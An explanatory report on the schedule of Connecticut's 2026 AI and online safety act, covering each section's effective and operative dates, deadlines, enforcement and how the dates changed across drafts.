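# When the Duties in Connecticut's AI Responsibility and Transparency Act Begin, October 2026 to January 2028

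## What the act is and how its start dates work

Connecticut Public Act 26-15 is a 2026 state law on artificial intelligence (AI) and social media. It places duties on companies that build or sell AI systems, on employers that let software influence decisions about staff, on social media platforms with users under 18, and on the state's own agencies. The law's 39 sections take effect on six dates. Five sections took effect on May 27, 2026, when the governor approved the act. The last section to start, on social media, takes effect on January 1, 2028.

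The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has no other title in its text. Lawyers often use its old bill number, Senate Bill 5 (SB 5). Supporters prefer "CART Act", short for Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act. IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026) gives that full name as the formal one, but nothing in the act's 74 pages establishes it.

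Governor Ned Lamont, Attorney General William Tong and State Senator James Maroney developed the law together, according to the governor's office in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). The Senate passed it 32 to 4 on April 21, 2026, after replacing the earlier bill's entire text. The House accepted the Senate's version 131 to 17 on May 1.

### When the governor signed it

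Lamont approved the act on May 27, according to both its last page and the official bill history, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute for S.B. No. 5* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act Concerning Online Safety (Public Act 26-15)* (2026) instead gives the signing date as May 11. The bill received its public act number that day but did not reach the governor until May 14.

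The more common mistake is to give June 2 as the date Lamont signed the act. He signed it six days earlier, on May 27, and held only a public ceremony on the morning of June 2. The Connecticut Senate Democrats' *AI Bill Signing Ceremony* (2026) advertised the event by saying he "will sign" the act, and WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026) reported the ceremony as the signing. His office announced on June 2 that he "has signed" the act, without saying when.

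Those six days matter for the five sections marked "Effective from passage", which in Connecticut practice means from the governor's approval. None of the five puts a duty on a private company, so the error has little practical effect.

Lamont also signed House Bill 5222 on June 2, according to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions* (2026). The bill became Public Act 26-100, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections* (2026). Inside Privacy describes it as modifying parts of SB 5, including the rule on AI subscriptions. However, *2026 Legislative Session* (2026), by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, lists the two subscription rules side by side, as if both applied. The disagreement affects which sellers have to comply but not when, because both rules began on October 1, 2026.

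### Four kinds of date

Every section of the act opens with its effective date in parentheses, for example "(Effective October 1, 2026)". This is the day the section becomes law. In some sections, the duties begin on the same day. For example, Sections 4 to 6 regulate AI companions, which are chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. These sections take effect on January 1, 2027, and companies that run such chatbots have to comply from that day.

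Sections 8 to 10 cover "automated employment-related decision technology" (here, employment decision technology), which is software whose output is a substantial factor in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. All three sections are labeled effective October 1, 2026, but the duty to tell workers and applicants about the software falls on a business that deploys it "on or after October 1, 2027", which is the operative date. The sections are therefore law for twelve months before any employer owes a notice under them.

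A deadline is the last day for finishing a task. Section 2 took effect on October 1, 2026, but it gives large frontier developers until January 1, 2027 to set up an anonymous channel for employees who want to report a catastrophic risk. (A frontier developer trains, or intends to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations; a large one also has, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in yearly revenue.)

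Some of the act's provisions have end dates. The technology fellowship that section 35 creates in the Attorney General's office ends on June 30, 2029. Section 12 allows the Attorney General to give a business 60 days to correct a violation of the employment rules before suing, but only for violations that occur on or before December 31, 2027.

Anyone who reads only the labels will therefore get part of the schedule wrong. As of early December 2026, 28 of the 39 sections are law. Six of those, sections 7 to 12, support the employment notices. An employer that relied on their label would think it was two months late, when it still has ten months before the notice duty begins. Wiggin and Dana's table avoids this problem by giving both dates, "Oct. 1, 2026 (applies Oct. 1, 2027)".

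The label can also make an existing duty look new. Since 2023, the Department of Administrative Services has had to compile a yearly inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use. Section 37, effective October 1, 2026, only adds items to that inventory.

Summaries for businesses can leave out the 13 sections that were already in effect before October 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026), for example, describes provisions "taking effect between October 2026 and January 2028", which is a fair guide for a company but omits those sections.

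### Why October 1 and July 1 keep recurring

Under Section 2-32 of the Connecticut General Statutes, reproduced in FindLaw's *Effective date of public and special acts* (2025), every public act takes effect on the first October 1 after the legislative session that passed it, unless the act specifies another date. This default does not apply here because each of the act's 39 sections has its own effective date. But 15 sections, the largest group, start on October 1, 2026, the same date the default would have set. The legislature's nonpartisan research staff also treat that date as the default. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) gives the effective date as October 1, 2026, "except when otherwise noted". An October 1 date is therefore weak evidence that anyone chose the day for a particular reason.

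July 1 is the first day of the state's fiscal year, and spending laws normally start then. For instance, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Making Adjustments to the State Budget* (2026), which changes the budget for the year ending June 30, 2027, takes effect on July 1, 2026. Eleven sections of Public Act 26-15 have a July 1 effective date, eight in 2026 and three in 2027. All eleven deal with state bodies, public schools or teacher training.

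### How the state enforces the duties

Most of the duties on companies are enforced through the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), a 1973 consumer protection law that bans unfair and deceptive practices in trade. The new act declares that a breach of the chatbot rules, for example, counts as such a practice. Wiggin and Dana explain that once a statute makes this declaration, proof of the breach is enough, without separate proof that the conduct was unfair or deceptive.

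CUTPA's section 42-110g normally gives anyone who has lost money or property through an unfair practice a private right of action, meaning that they can sue without waiting for the state. They can sue alone or as part of a class, and the court can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees. The new act mostly rules out such suits. Sections 1, 5, 12 and 15 each reserve enforcement "solely" to the Attorney General, make section 42-110g inapplicable, and state that they create no private right of action. Wiggin and Dana count eight provisions from the 2026 session that reserve enforcement in this way, five of them in this act, compared with four in all earlier Connecticut law.

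Two sections depart from this pattern. Section 6, on chatbots and minors, includes the word "solely" but omits the other two clauses. Section 39, on social media, has none of the three, so Wiggin and Dana list its enforcement as not reserved to the Attorney General. Under the plain text, a person with a measurable financial loss could sue a social media platform starting in 2028.

Read literally, "solely" probably also bars the Commissioner of Consumer Protection from enforcing the reserved sections. The commissioner can ordinarily hold hearings on CUTPA violations and impose penalties under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Unfair Trade Practices* (2026).

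A court can order a business to pay up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the business "knew or should have known" that its conduct broke the ban, according to the statute's text in FindLaw's *Civil penalties*. The State of Connecticut's *The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA)* puts the maximum penalty for violating a restraining order at $25,000. These amounts appear to be current, because the official 2026 supplement to the statutes changes two other parts of CUTPA but not the penalty section, and Inside Privacy used the $5,000 figure after the June signing. The act does not say how to count violations. If a chatbot lacked a safety protocol, a penalty for one violation would be trivial for a large company, but a penalty for every user would not.

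Some duties are not enforced through CUTPA. Under section 2, frontier developers face a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, even if the violation was not wilful, and the Attorney General can also seek a court order. Sections 13 and 14 amend the state's employment discrimination law, so complaints follow that law's procedure. Section 26, on questions to employers about the role of AI in mass layoffs, and section 38, on state agencies' use of AI, specify no penalty.

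### The schedule from May 2026 to March 2028

The table follows the text of the act. "In force" means that the duty or power applied in early December 2026.

| Date | Kind of date | Section | Who is bound | Duty or power | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 27, 2026 | Effective | 16 | Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering | Supply AI advisers to legislative leaders who ask | In force |
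| | Effective | 28 | Economic development commissioner | Cover AI in the state's economic strategy | In force |
| | Effective | 29 | Policy institute at the University of Connecticut | Study AI's effect on the workforce | In force |
| | Effective | 32 | Comptroller | May help steer a health AI competition | In force |
| | Effective | 35 | Attorney General | Appoint a technology fellow | In force |
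| July 1, 2026 | Effective | 17 | Board of Regents for Higher Education | Create an online AI Academy | In force |
| | Effective | 18 | AI working group | Recommend further laws and policies | In force |
| | Effective | 23–25 | Education Department; technology talent committee | May support workforce and AI training | In force |
| | Effective | 27, 34 | Teacher training programs; public schools | Teach computer science, in schools including AI | In force |
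| | Effective | 31 | Office of Higher Education | Coordinate AI work among universities | In force |
| July 31, 2026 | Deadline | 18 | Appointing officials | Name the working group's members | Date passed |
| August 31, 2026 | Deadline | 18 | Working group's chairs | Hold the first meeting | Date passed |
| October 1, 2026 | Effective | 1 | Sellers of AI subscriptions | Disclose key terms and obtain written acceptance | In force |
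| | Effective | 2 | Frontier developers | Protect whistleblowers and tell them their rights | In force |
| | Effective | 7–12 | Makers and users of employment decision technology | See October 1, 2027 | Law, but no notices due |
| | Effective | 13, 14 | Employers | Cannot cite the technology as a defense to discrimination claims | In force |
| | Effective | 15 | Makers of image, audio and video generators with over 1 million monthly users | Embed data that show a file's AI origin | In force |
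| | Effective | 26 | Employers that file federal layoff notices | State whether AI or other technology is a cause | In force |
| | Effective | 30 | Treasurer | Publicize the AI Academy | In force |
| | Effective | 37 | Department of Administrative Services | Add detail to the inventory of state AI systems | In force |
| | Effective | 38 | State agencies | Follow state standards when using or buying AI | In force |
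| December 31, 2026 | Deadline | 17 | Board of Regents | Have the AI Academy established | To come |
| | Deadline | 37 | Department of Administrative Services | Complete the first expanded inventory | To come |
| January 1, 2027 | Deadline | 2 | Large frontier developers | Have an anonymous reporting channel | To come |
| | Deadline | 16, 29 | Academy fellows; policy institute | Report to the legislature | To come |
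| | Effective | 4–6 | Operators of AI companions | Follow safety, disclosure and child protection rules | To come |
| | Effective | 19–22 | Four state offices | Publicize the AI Academy | To come |
| February 1, 2027 | Deadline | 18 | AI working group | Report to the legislature | To come |
| July 1, 2027 | Effective | 3 | Economic development commissioner | Plan a program for testing AI under lighter rules | To come |
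| | Effective | 33 | Department of Consumer Protection | Run a pilot of independent checks on AI models | To come |
| | Effective | 36 | Chief Data Officer | Review state data for use in AI | To come |
| | Deadline | 24 | Technology talent committee | Partner with colleges on AI training | To come |
| October 1, 2027 | Operative | 8–10 | Makers and users of employment decision technology | Share information; notify workers and applicants | To come |
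| December 31, 2027 | End | 12 | Attorney General | Last day on which a violation can qualify for a cure period | To come |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline | 3, 36 | Economic development commissioner; Chief Data Officer | Recommend legislation; finish the data review | To come |
| | Effective | 39 | Social media platforms | Restrict personalized feeds and notifications for minors | To come |
| March 1, 2028 | Deadline | 39 | Social media platforms | Publish the first yearly usage figures | To come |

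The state must evaluate the pilot of independent checks by December 31, 2028. The policy institute reports on the pilot by January 31, 2029, and the pilot ends on June 30, 2030.

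## How the start dates changed while the bill was being written

The Connecticut Senate passed AI bills in 2024 and 2025, both numbered SB 2. Both died in the House after Governor Lamont opposed them. Their main rules covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning software that makes or heavily influences important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies that built or used such software would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

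The 2024 bill would have started those duties in February 2026, more than a year and a half after the Senate's vote. Lamont threatened a veto, and the House let the session end without voting. The 2025 bill moved the start to October 2026. Lamont still objected, and the House again did not vote.

The 2026 bill dealt separately with chatbots, hiring software, AI-generated images and other subjects, each with its own start date, and had no general category of high-risk systems. The employment part is closest to the earlier bills, and its notices begin in October 2027. For an employer that screens applicants with software, the start of the main duties therefore moved from February 2026 to October 2026, and then to October 2027.

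### Two versions, nineteen days apart

On April 2, 2026, the Connecticut General Assembly printed the file copy, the version of the bill that its General Law Committee had approved. On April 21, the Senate passed a replacement text, Senate Amendment A, which the General Assembly lists under the names of 24 senators and four representatives. The act has the same start dates as this amendment.

In both versions, 15 sections take effect on October 1, 2026 and seven on January 1, 2027, but they are not all the same sections. Several of the most important dates are operative dates or deadlines inside a section, which a comparison of effective dates would miss. The table is therefore organized by subject.

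| Subject | File copy, April 2 | Senate Amendment A, April 21 | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies and employers** | | | |
| AI subscription terms | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | None |
| Whistleblower protection at frontier developers | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | None |
| Anonymous reporting channel at large frontier developers | By January 1, 2027 | By January 1, 2027 | None |
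| Quarterly reports to those developers' officers and directors | From May 1, 2027 | "At least quarterly" | Start date removed |
| AI companions | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | None |
| Notices about employment decision technology | October 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 | None |
| Separate notice under discrimination law | October 1, 2026 | Partly merged into the notice above | One year later |
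| Explanation of an adverse employment decision | October 1, 2027 | No equivalent | Duty removed |
| Cure period for employment duties | No end date | Violations up to December 31, 2027 | End date added |
| Labeling of AI-generated content | October 1, 2027 | October 1, 2026, for a narrower duty | One year earlier |
| Question about AI in mass layoffs | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | None |
| Social media and minors | No equivalent | January 1, 2028 | New |
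| **State bodies** | | | |
| Plan for a regulatory sandbox | July 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 | None |
| Outside checks on AI | Safe harbor from October 1, 2026 | Pilot from July 1, 2027 | Nine months later |
| First report on AI and the workforce | By October 1, 2026 | By January 1, 2027 | Three months later |
| AI cooperation among universities | From passage; program by January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2026 | Later start; deadline removed |
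| AI in health care | Program by July 1, 2026 | Optional role in a competition | Deadline removed |
| Connecticut AI Academy | By December 31, 2026 | By December 31, 2026 | None |
| AI working group's report | By February 1, 2027 | By February 1, 2027 | None |
| Technology advisory board | First meeting by November 1, 2026 | No equivalent | Board removed |
| Limits on AI under state union contracts | October 1, 2026 | No equivalent | Rule removed |
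| State agencies' use and purchase of AI | No equivalent | October 1, 2026 | New |
| Review of state data for use in AI | No equivalent | July 1, 2027 | New |

Whenever lawmakers changed the start date of a duty on companies, they also rewrote the duty. They heavily rewrote several other duties without changing their start dates.

### The dates that moved

The rule on AI-generated content is the only company duty that clearly moved forward. Section 15 of the file copy would have taken effect on October 1, 2026. Starting October 1, 2027, it would have required developers of systems that can generate synthetic content to mark the output so that ordinary people could detect it. The rule exempted text-only content but had no minimum number of users, so it would have covered small developers as well as large ones.

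Section 15 of Senate Amendment A keeps the effective date and sets no later operative date. It applies only to makers of image, audio and video generators with more than one million monthly users, and requires them to embed provenance data (information in a file about its origin and history of changes) as far as is "commercially and technically reasonable". The duty therefore starts a year earlier only for the largest providers, and it is lighter than the one it replaced. A developer with 50,000 users, which would have had to mark its output from October 2027, has no such duty under the act. The new section also makes a breach an unfair trade practice, whereas the old one named no penalty.

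A less visible change delayed a duty to give notice about software used in employment decisions. The file copy required two separate notices. Sections 9 and 10 had the operative date of October 1, 2027 that remains in the act. Section 14, which amended the state's employment discrimination law, had no operative date, so from October 1, 2026, an employer would have committed a discriminatory practice by failing to tell a person in advance that software would help decide on hiring, dismissal, pay or other conditions of work. The notice would have had to give the software's trade name and the types and sources of personal information it would analyze.

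Senate Amendment A removed that notice from the discrimination law and put much of its content into section 10, where it applies from October 1, 2027. The date for the employment notices did not move, but under the April 2 text workers and applicants would have learned a year earlier which product was assessing them.

The change to the cure period, by contrast, went against employers. Section 13 of the file copy let the Attorney General allow 60 days for a correction and set no end date for that option. The act ends the option on December 31, 2027, so it covers only the first 92 days of the notice requirement. The act also changed the wording on what follows a failed cure from "shall bring an action" to "may bring an action", which gives the Attorney General discretion over whether to sue.

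For large frontier developers, lawmakers kept the January 1, 2027 deadline for an anonymous reporting channel but loosened most of the timetable that followed it. The file copy required companies to send monthly updates to any employee who had filed a report, and to report to their officers and directors by May 1, 2027 and every three months after that. Senate Amendment A changed the monthly updates to "reasonable updates" and required companies to share employees' reports with officers and directors "at least quarterly", without setting a first date. Removing the May 1 date did not necessarily give companies more time, because three months from a report filed in early January 2027 would end in early April.

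The notice that every frontier developer must give its remote staff changed in a similar way. Under the file copy, a developer could comply by posting a notice in the workplace and sending it to remote employees "annually". In the act, the word is "periodically" instead.

Several state programs lost dates or got later ones, usually along with a change in who would run them:

- The file copy told the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI and employment by July 1, 2026 and to report every year from October 1, 2026. The act instead orders a single study from the University of Connecticut's policy institute, due by January 1, 2027.
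- The economic development department was to have a program for AI cooperation running by January 1, 2027. The job went to the Office of Higher Education, with effect from July 1, 2026 and no deadline for the program as a whole.
- The Office of Health Strategy was to create a program for AI in health care by July 1, 2026. In its place, the Comptroller may help steer a competition during the fiscal year that ends on June 30, 2027.

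### The dates that stayed

The start date for the AI companion rules stayed at January 1, 2027, but the rules themselves changed a great deal. The file copy defined an AI companion as a model that communicates in natural language and simulates human conversation, with exceptions for customer service, research assistance and similar uses. Senate Amendment A added that the system must be able to sustain a relationship over several interactions, and it lists seven exceptions. The file copy also required companies to remind every user once an hour that they were talking to an AI. The final text requires reminders only where a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, and it allows three hours between reminders for adults.

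The employment notices kept their start date of October 1, 2027, although their section was similarly rewritten. The file copy would have started one more duty that day. If an employer's software contributed to a decision against a worker or applicant, the employer would have had to explain the main reasons and let the person inspect and correct any personal data that came from elsewhere. Senate Amendment A has no such duty. It also probably covers fewer products, because it narrows the definition of the software from a process whose output is more than a minor factor in a decision to a technology whose output "meaningfully alters the outcome".

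Both versions of the bill have the economic development commissioner start work on July 1, 2027 on a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies could test AI products under lighter rules, and recommend legislation for it by January 1, 2028. The final text also requires the commissioner to contact other states' sandbox programs about a joint one, but doesn't extend the deadline. The AI working group also kept its February 1, 2027 deadline, though its list of subjects grew to include liability for what AI agents do on behalf of small businesses.

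The subscription rule starts on October 1, 2026, in both versions, but Senate Amendment A made that date firmer. The file copy required sellers to use a notice "in a form and manner prescribed by" the Commissioner of Consumer Protection, who also had to adopt regulations. If the commissioner had not finished by October, sellers would have had a legal duty without knowing what form the notice should take. The amendment removed both the prescribed form and the regulations, so the duty could begin on October 1 without further state action.

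### The dates that came with new sections

The April 2 file copy had no section on social media, and its latest effective date was July 1, 2027. Senate Amendment A added section 39, on feeds and notifications for minors, a subject lawmakers were also considering in House Bill 5037. The section takes effect on January 1, 2028, three months after the employment notices, which extended the act's schedule for companies. The first yearly usage figures are due by March 1, 2028. Because the file copy has no earlier version of the section, comparing the two texts cannot show whether anyone bargained over those dates.

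The other additions mostly impose duties on the state. They include the standards for agencies' use of AI, the larger inventory of their AI systems, the Chief Data Officer's review of state data and the Attorney General's technology fellowship.

### What Maroney's earlier amendment adds

A third text helps narrow down when these changes happened. Senator Maroney, the Senate chair of the General Law Committee, filed an amendment under his name alone (LCO 4261) that would also have replaced the entire bill. The Senate never adopted it. The amendment is undated, but it amends the file copy, so it dates from April 2 or later. Its number is lower than that of Senate Amendment A (LCO 4418), which suggests that staff drafted it first.

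LCO 4261 already has nearly all the final dates. The provenance duty begins on October 1, 2026, the cure period covers violations through December 31, 2027, and the quarterly reports have no start date. The draft no longer includes the separate notice under discrimination law. It has the social media section, with both of its 2028 dates.

Among the sections that appear in both amendments, only one has a different effective date. It concerns outside checks on AI, a subject on which the three texts differ widely:

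| | File copy | LCO 4261 | Senate Amendment A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Safe harbor for businesses that follow approved guidelines | Pilot of independent certification | Pilot of independent verification |
| Effective date | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | July 1, 2027 |
| End date | None | June 30, 2030 | June 30, 2030 |
| State's evaluation due | None | December 31, 2028 | December 31, 2028 |
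| Policy institute's report due | None | January 31, 2028 | January 31, 2029 |

The nine-month delay shortened the pilot from 45 months to 36, because the end date did not change. The change to the policy institute's deadline looks like the correction of a mistake, because LCO 4261 would have required the institute to report the evaluation's results eleven months before the evaluation was due.

LCO 4261 required the Office of Workforce Strategy to report on AI's effects on jobs by July 1, 2027, in addition to the university study. Senate Amendment A dropped that report and its deadline but kept the study.

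The file copy, LCO 4261 and Senate Amendment A all start the chatbot rules on January 1, 2027, but they differ on penalties for AI companion companies. For breaches of the general safety and disclosure rules, the file copy set a maximum of $15,000 a day for each violation, and LCO 4261 cut this to $1,000 per violation. Both allowed up to $25,000 for each violation of the rules on minors and gave users and parents an express right to sue. Senate Amendment A replaced these penalties and the right to sue with enforcement through the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA).

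## What the state itself must do, from May 2026 onward

The 13 sections of the act that took effect before October 2026 concern state offices, schools and colleges, and the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering, which advises the state. Only two of the state's deadlines fell before December 2026, and both concerned the AI working group. Four more tasks are due on December 31, 2026, or January 1, 2027.

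### Work that began when the governor approved the act

The largest task that began on May 27 belongs to the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut, which must study how AI affects the state's workforce. The study must assess ways of tracking layoffs linked to AI, and AI's possible effects on entry-level jobs, women and groups underrepresented in the workforce. It must also plan for several scenarios, from low to high use of AI. The institute must then turn its findings into a strategy, with recommendations on what data agencies should collect, how often the state should publish an analysis and which training programs should change. The report is due on January 1, 2027, 219 days after May 27.

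Late in that period, on October 1, the state began requiring employers that file federal layoff notices to tell the Labor Department whether AI or another technological change played a part. The institute can therefore use at most three months of their answers, and the state began asking before it had the institute's advice on how to track such layoffs.

The science academy's report is due on the same day. Section 16 lets legislative leaders ask the academy for a fellow to liaise with the academy, the Attorney General's office and the economic development department. The General Law Committee's report on the bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) describes the purpose as non-partisan technical advice. The state does not pay the fellows, whose subjects include how businesses adopt AI, shared high-performance computing, research across health care providers, and a computer model for simulating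 the effects of policies.

However, no leader has to ask for a fellow, and if none did, nobody would write the joint report. The Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering has supplied such an adviser before. In May 2025, it announced that Stephen R. Nichols would work on AI policy at the legislature as a fellow (*Stephen R. Nichols named CASE*, 2025), and Senator Maroney called him the first of the academy's science and technology policy fellows.

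Section 35 requires the Attorney General to appoint a technology fellow in partnership with a nonprofit organization, but sets no appointment date or separate budget. The fellow is to help the office learn about AI, cybersecurity and data privacy, and to advise on proposed legislation and enforcement materials. The program runs until June 30, 2029, so the office could have this help when each remaining group of company duties begins. The fellow could be more useful than many of the reports, since the Attorney General enforces most of those duties.

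Section 28 requires the economic development commissioner's strategic plan to include a technology plan covering AI, quantum computing and advanced manufacturing. The commissioner has to submit the strategic plan to the governor every four years, counting from July 1, 2019, so the first one that must include a technology plan is due on July 1, 2027.

### The working group and the AI Academy

Section 18, in effect since July 1, 2026, gives the AI working group 16 voting members. Six seats go to industries that develop or use AI, or related industries, and two each go to labor organizations, small businesses, university academics and the science academy. The other two have no set category. Thirteen officials, including the Attorney General and the state's Chief Data Officer, take part without a vote.

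Legislative leaders, committee leaders and the governor had to name the working group's voting members by July 31. It is unconfirmed whether they all did. The group had to hold its first meeting by Monday, August 31. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut's AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026), published on Wednesday, September 2, says the meeting took place "this week", so the group either met on the last permitted day or missed the deadline by a day or two. August 31 is more likely, because two later meetings were also on Mondays. The state's public affairs network, CT-N, recorded both in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group September 14th Meeting* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group November 16th Meeting* (2026).

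At the first meeting, members agreed to review the AI laws Connecticut has passed and decide what the state should start, stop and continue doing. Maroney and Representative Roland Lemar, who chair the General Law Committee, lead the group with Vince Wilczynski of the science academy.

The group's report is due on February 1, 2027, five months after its first meeting. By then the group has to propose legislation on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and on requiring social media platforms to signal when they display AI-generated content. It also has to develop proposals for a special court for technology cases and make recommendations on a permanent AI advisory council. The group dissolves on February 1 or when it submits the report, whichever is later.

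The Board of Regents for Higher Education must establish the Connecticut AI Academy by December 31, 2026, on behalf of Charter Oak State College, a public online college. The academy offers online courses and is not connected to the science academy. A similar program already existed. Connecticut Public's *CT launches free AI academy to address workforce demands* (2025) reported that Charter Oak and Google launched it in January 2025, giving residents a month of free training in generative AI. The outlet described it as common ground between Maroney and Governor Lamont, who disagreed about regulating AI. By September 2025 the college planned to expand it because of high enrollment, according to WSHU's *CT AI Academy to expand following high demand* (2025). In March 2026, two months before the act, Connecticut State Colleges and Universities (2026) announced an extension to small businesses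 and school districts.

The board can therefore build on a working program, but the act requires more than the original month of training. The academy must have courses for people aged 13 to 20, for nonprofit organizations and for teachers, and material the Labor Department can include in its own training programs. The board must also develop certificates and badges for those who finish a course.

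Other offices must advertise the academy, and their dates mostly follow its deadline. From January 1, 2027, the Labor Department must tell everyone who claims unemployment benefits about the courses, and the Secretary of the State must tell small businesses. The Treasurer's duty started earlier, on October 1, 2026. That office must try to reach the parents of children in the Connecticut Baby Bond Trust, a state investment fund for children from low-income families. The earlier date is practical only because courses were already running.

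Public schools have had to include AI in their computer science teaching since July 1, 2026. Since the same day, the Office of Higher Education has had to bring universities, companies and public institutions together at least every quarter to discuss AI skills, and hold a research symposium at least once a year. The act doesn't set a date for the first meeting or the first symposium.

### State agencies' own use of AI

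Section 38 took effect on October 1, 2026, and restricts how agencies use and buy AI. An agency, or anyone acting for it, can use AI in delivering public assistance only if it follows standards set by the Office of Policy and Management and the Department of Administrative Services. The same condition applies to any function that materially affects people's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare. The condition also covers software that agencies were already running before October.

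The two offices have no deadline for writing the standards, and the act has no instructions for agencies if none exist. Lawmakers probably had existing policies in mind. According to the State of Connecticut's *AI Board and Governance*, the state set up an advisory group in spring 2024 to offer guidance and standards on AI. One official from each office co-chairs the group. The state also already has a Responsible Use Framework for AI.

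An agency with authority to buy an AI system must also complete an impact assessment, whose contents depend on the same standards. It must send the assessment to the Commissioner of Administrative Services and post it on its website at least 60 days before deploying the system. The section took effect on October 1, so an agency that posted its assessment that day could deploy the system on November 30 at the earliest. An agency that wanted a system running on January 1, 2027 had to post by November 2, and one that posts on December 7 must wait until February 5.

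The waiting period covers more than high-risk purchases. An agency buying software that transcribes its meetings would apparently have to wait as long as one buying a system that screens benefit claims. The act exempts cybersecurity tools, data analytics tools and systems "where artificial intelligence is incidental and not determinative", but it is unclear how much of the list that condition limits. If it limits only systems, every data analytics tool is exempt, but if it limits all three items, an analytics tool that depends on AI needs an assessment. Under either reading, software that an agency's staff write themselves seems to fall outside the 60-day rule, because the duty to assess arises from authority to "procure, purchase or acquire".

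Section 37 expands the Department of Administrative Services' yearly inventory of these systems. The inventory already covered each system's vendor, purpose, role in decisions and any impact assessment made beforehand. The list due on December 31, 2026, must add the date of the last assessment, whether the system has access to personal information, and its known risks to residents, communities and state employees. The department must publish the list but needs to supply each item only "to the extent practicable based on available data".

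The inventory has no exception for systems in which AI is incidental, so it should include some that section 38 leaves out. Readers will learn little about the 60-day rule from the first expanded edition, because no system subject to that rule could start before November 30 and the edition will cover at most a month of such deployments.

### A sandbox plan, outside checks and public data

On July 1, 2027, the economic development commissioner must start planning the regulatory sandbox, a program that would let companies test AI products under lighter rules. A company would have to apply, and its test would be limited in time and scale. For example, an insurer might try an AI claims system on a few hundred customers before meeting every rule that would apply to a full launch. The state can then see how the product behaves before deciding whether to change the rules.

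Section 3 requires the commissioner to plan the sandbox but does not create it. The commissioner has six months to draw up the plan and send recommendations for any legislation the sandbox needs to the governor and four legislative committees, which cover commerce, banking, insurance and public health. The General Law Committee, which handled the act, is not one of the four. If the sandbox needs a new law, no company could enter it until lawmakers passed one, in 2028 at the earliest.

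Section 33 starts a pilot program of independent verification on the same day, in which state-approved private organizations check whether a company's AI model meets set standards for preventing harm. An organization applying to the Department of Consumer Protection must name the risks it will check, define an acceptable level for each, and propose measurements and targets. The department can approve up to five organizations, and it signs an agreement with each on the scope of its work. They must have procedures for checking a model again after a material change, such as new training data or a new use, and for suspending the model's verification if necessary.

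For the pilot, the act refers to "best practices" for preventing injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harms, so a verified model does not necessarily comply with the law. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, however, describes the pilot as a way to ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy.

If a person sues a company over an injury or property damage that a model caused, the company can offer its verification as evidence, provided that the verification covered that type of harm. The company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the organization or failed to make a correction that the organization required. Nobody can use the verification in an enforcement case brought by the Attorney General or a state agency, such as a case the Attorney General brings against a company for breaking the chatbot rules.

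The third task of July 1, 2027, belongs to the Chief Data Officer. State agencies already list their "high value data" every year. By January 1, 2028, the officer must review those lists, then identify and publish data that businesses, nonprofits and others could use in AI systems to support economic development. Before publishing the data, officials must decide how to protect privacy, for instance by combining records or removing names, and write procedures to keep the data from leading to unlawful discrimination.

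### Which results arrive before the companies' duties

All of the state's reports are due too late for the company duties that began on October 1, 2026. The table compares the reports' deadlines with the start dates of the three later groups of duties.

| State report or review | Due | AI companion rules, January 1, 2027 | Employment notices, October 1, 2027 | Social media rules, January 1, 2028 |
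|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce study; science academy fellows' report | January 1, 2027 | Same day | 9 months before | 12 months before |
| Working group's report | February 1, 2027 | 1 month after | 8 months before | 11 months before |
| Sandbox recommendations; data review | January 1, 2028 | 12 months after | 3 months after | Same day |
| Evaluation of the verification pilot | December 31, 2028 | 24 months after | 15 months after | 12 months after |

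The chatbot rules will therefore start without any of these results. The working group's report is the most likely to affect the employment and social media duties, because the group is already reviewing the state's AI laws and will report during the 2027 legislative session. Lawmakers would still have to pass a bill to change either duty. The General Law Committee's report describes the group's purpose as recommending future policy, which suggests the committee did not design it as a check on duties already in the bill.

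The workforce study also arrives before the employment notices, but it mainly covers how AI changes the number and kind of jobs. Employers use the notices to tell individual workers and applicants that software is helping to judge them. The study is more relevant to the question about layoffs that employers have had to answer since October. The Labor Commissioner decides the form of that question and could reword it after reading the study, without waiting for the legislature.

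## Duties on companies that began on October 1, 2026

The question about layoffs is one of five sets of company rules that began on October 1, 2026. The others cover AI subscriptions, whistleblowers at frontier developers, provenance data in AI-generated media, and discrimination claims involving employment decision technology. The 60-day cure period in section 12 does not apply to any of them. The Attorney General enforces the rules on subscriptions, whistleblowers and provenance data, and those sections do not require the office to give a company time to correct a first violation before suing. It is unconfirmed whether the office has opened any such case since October.

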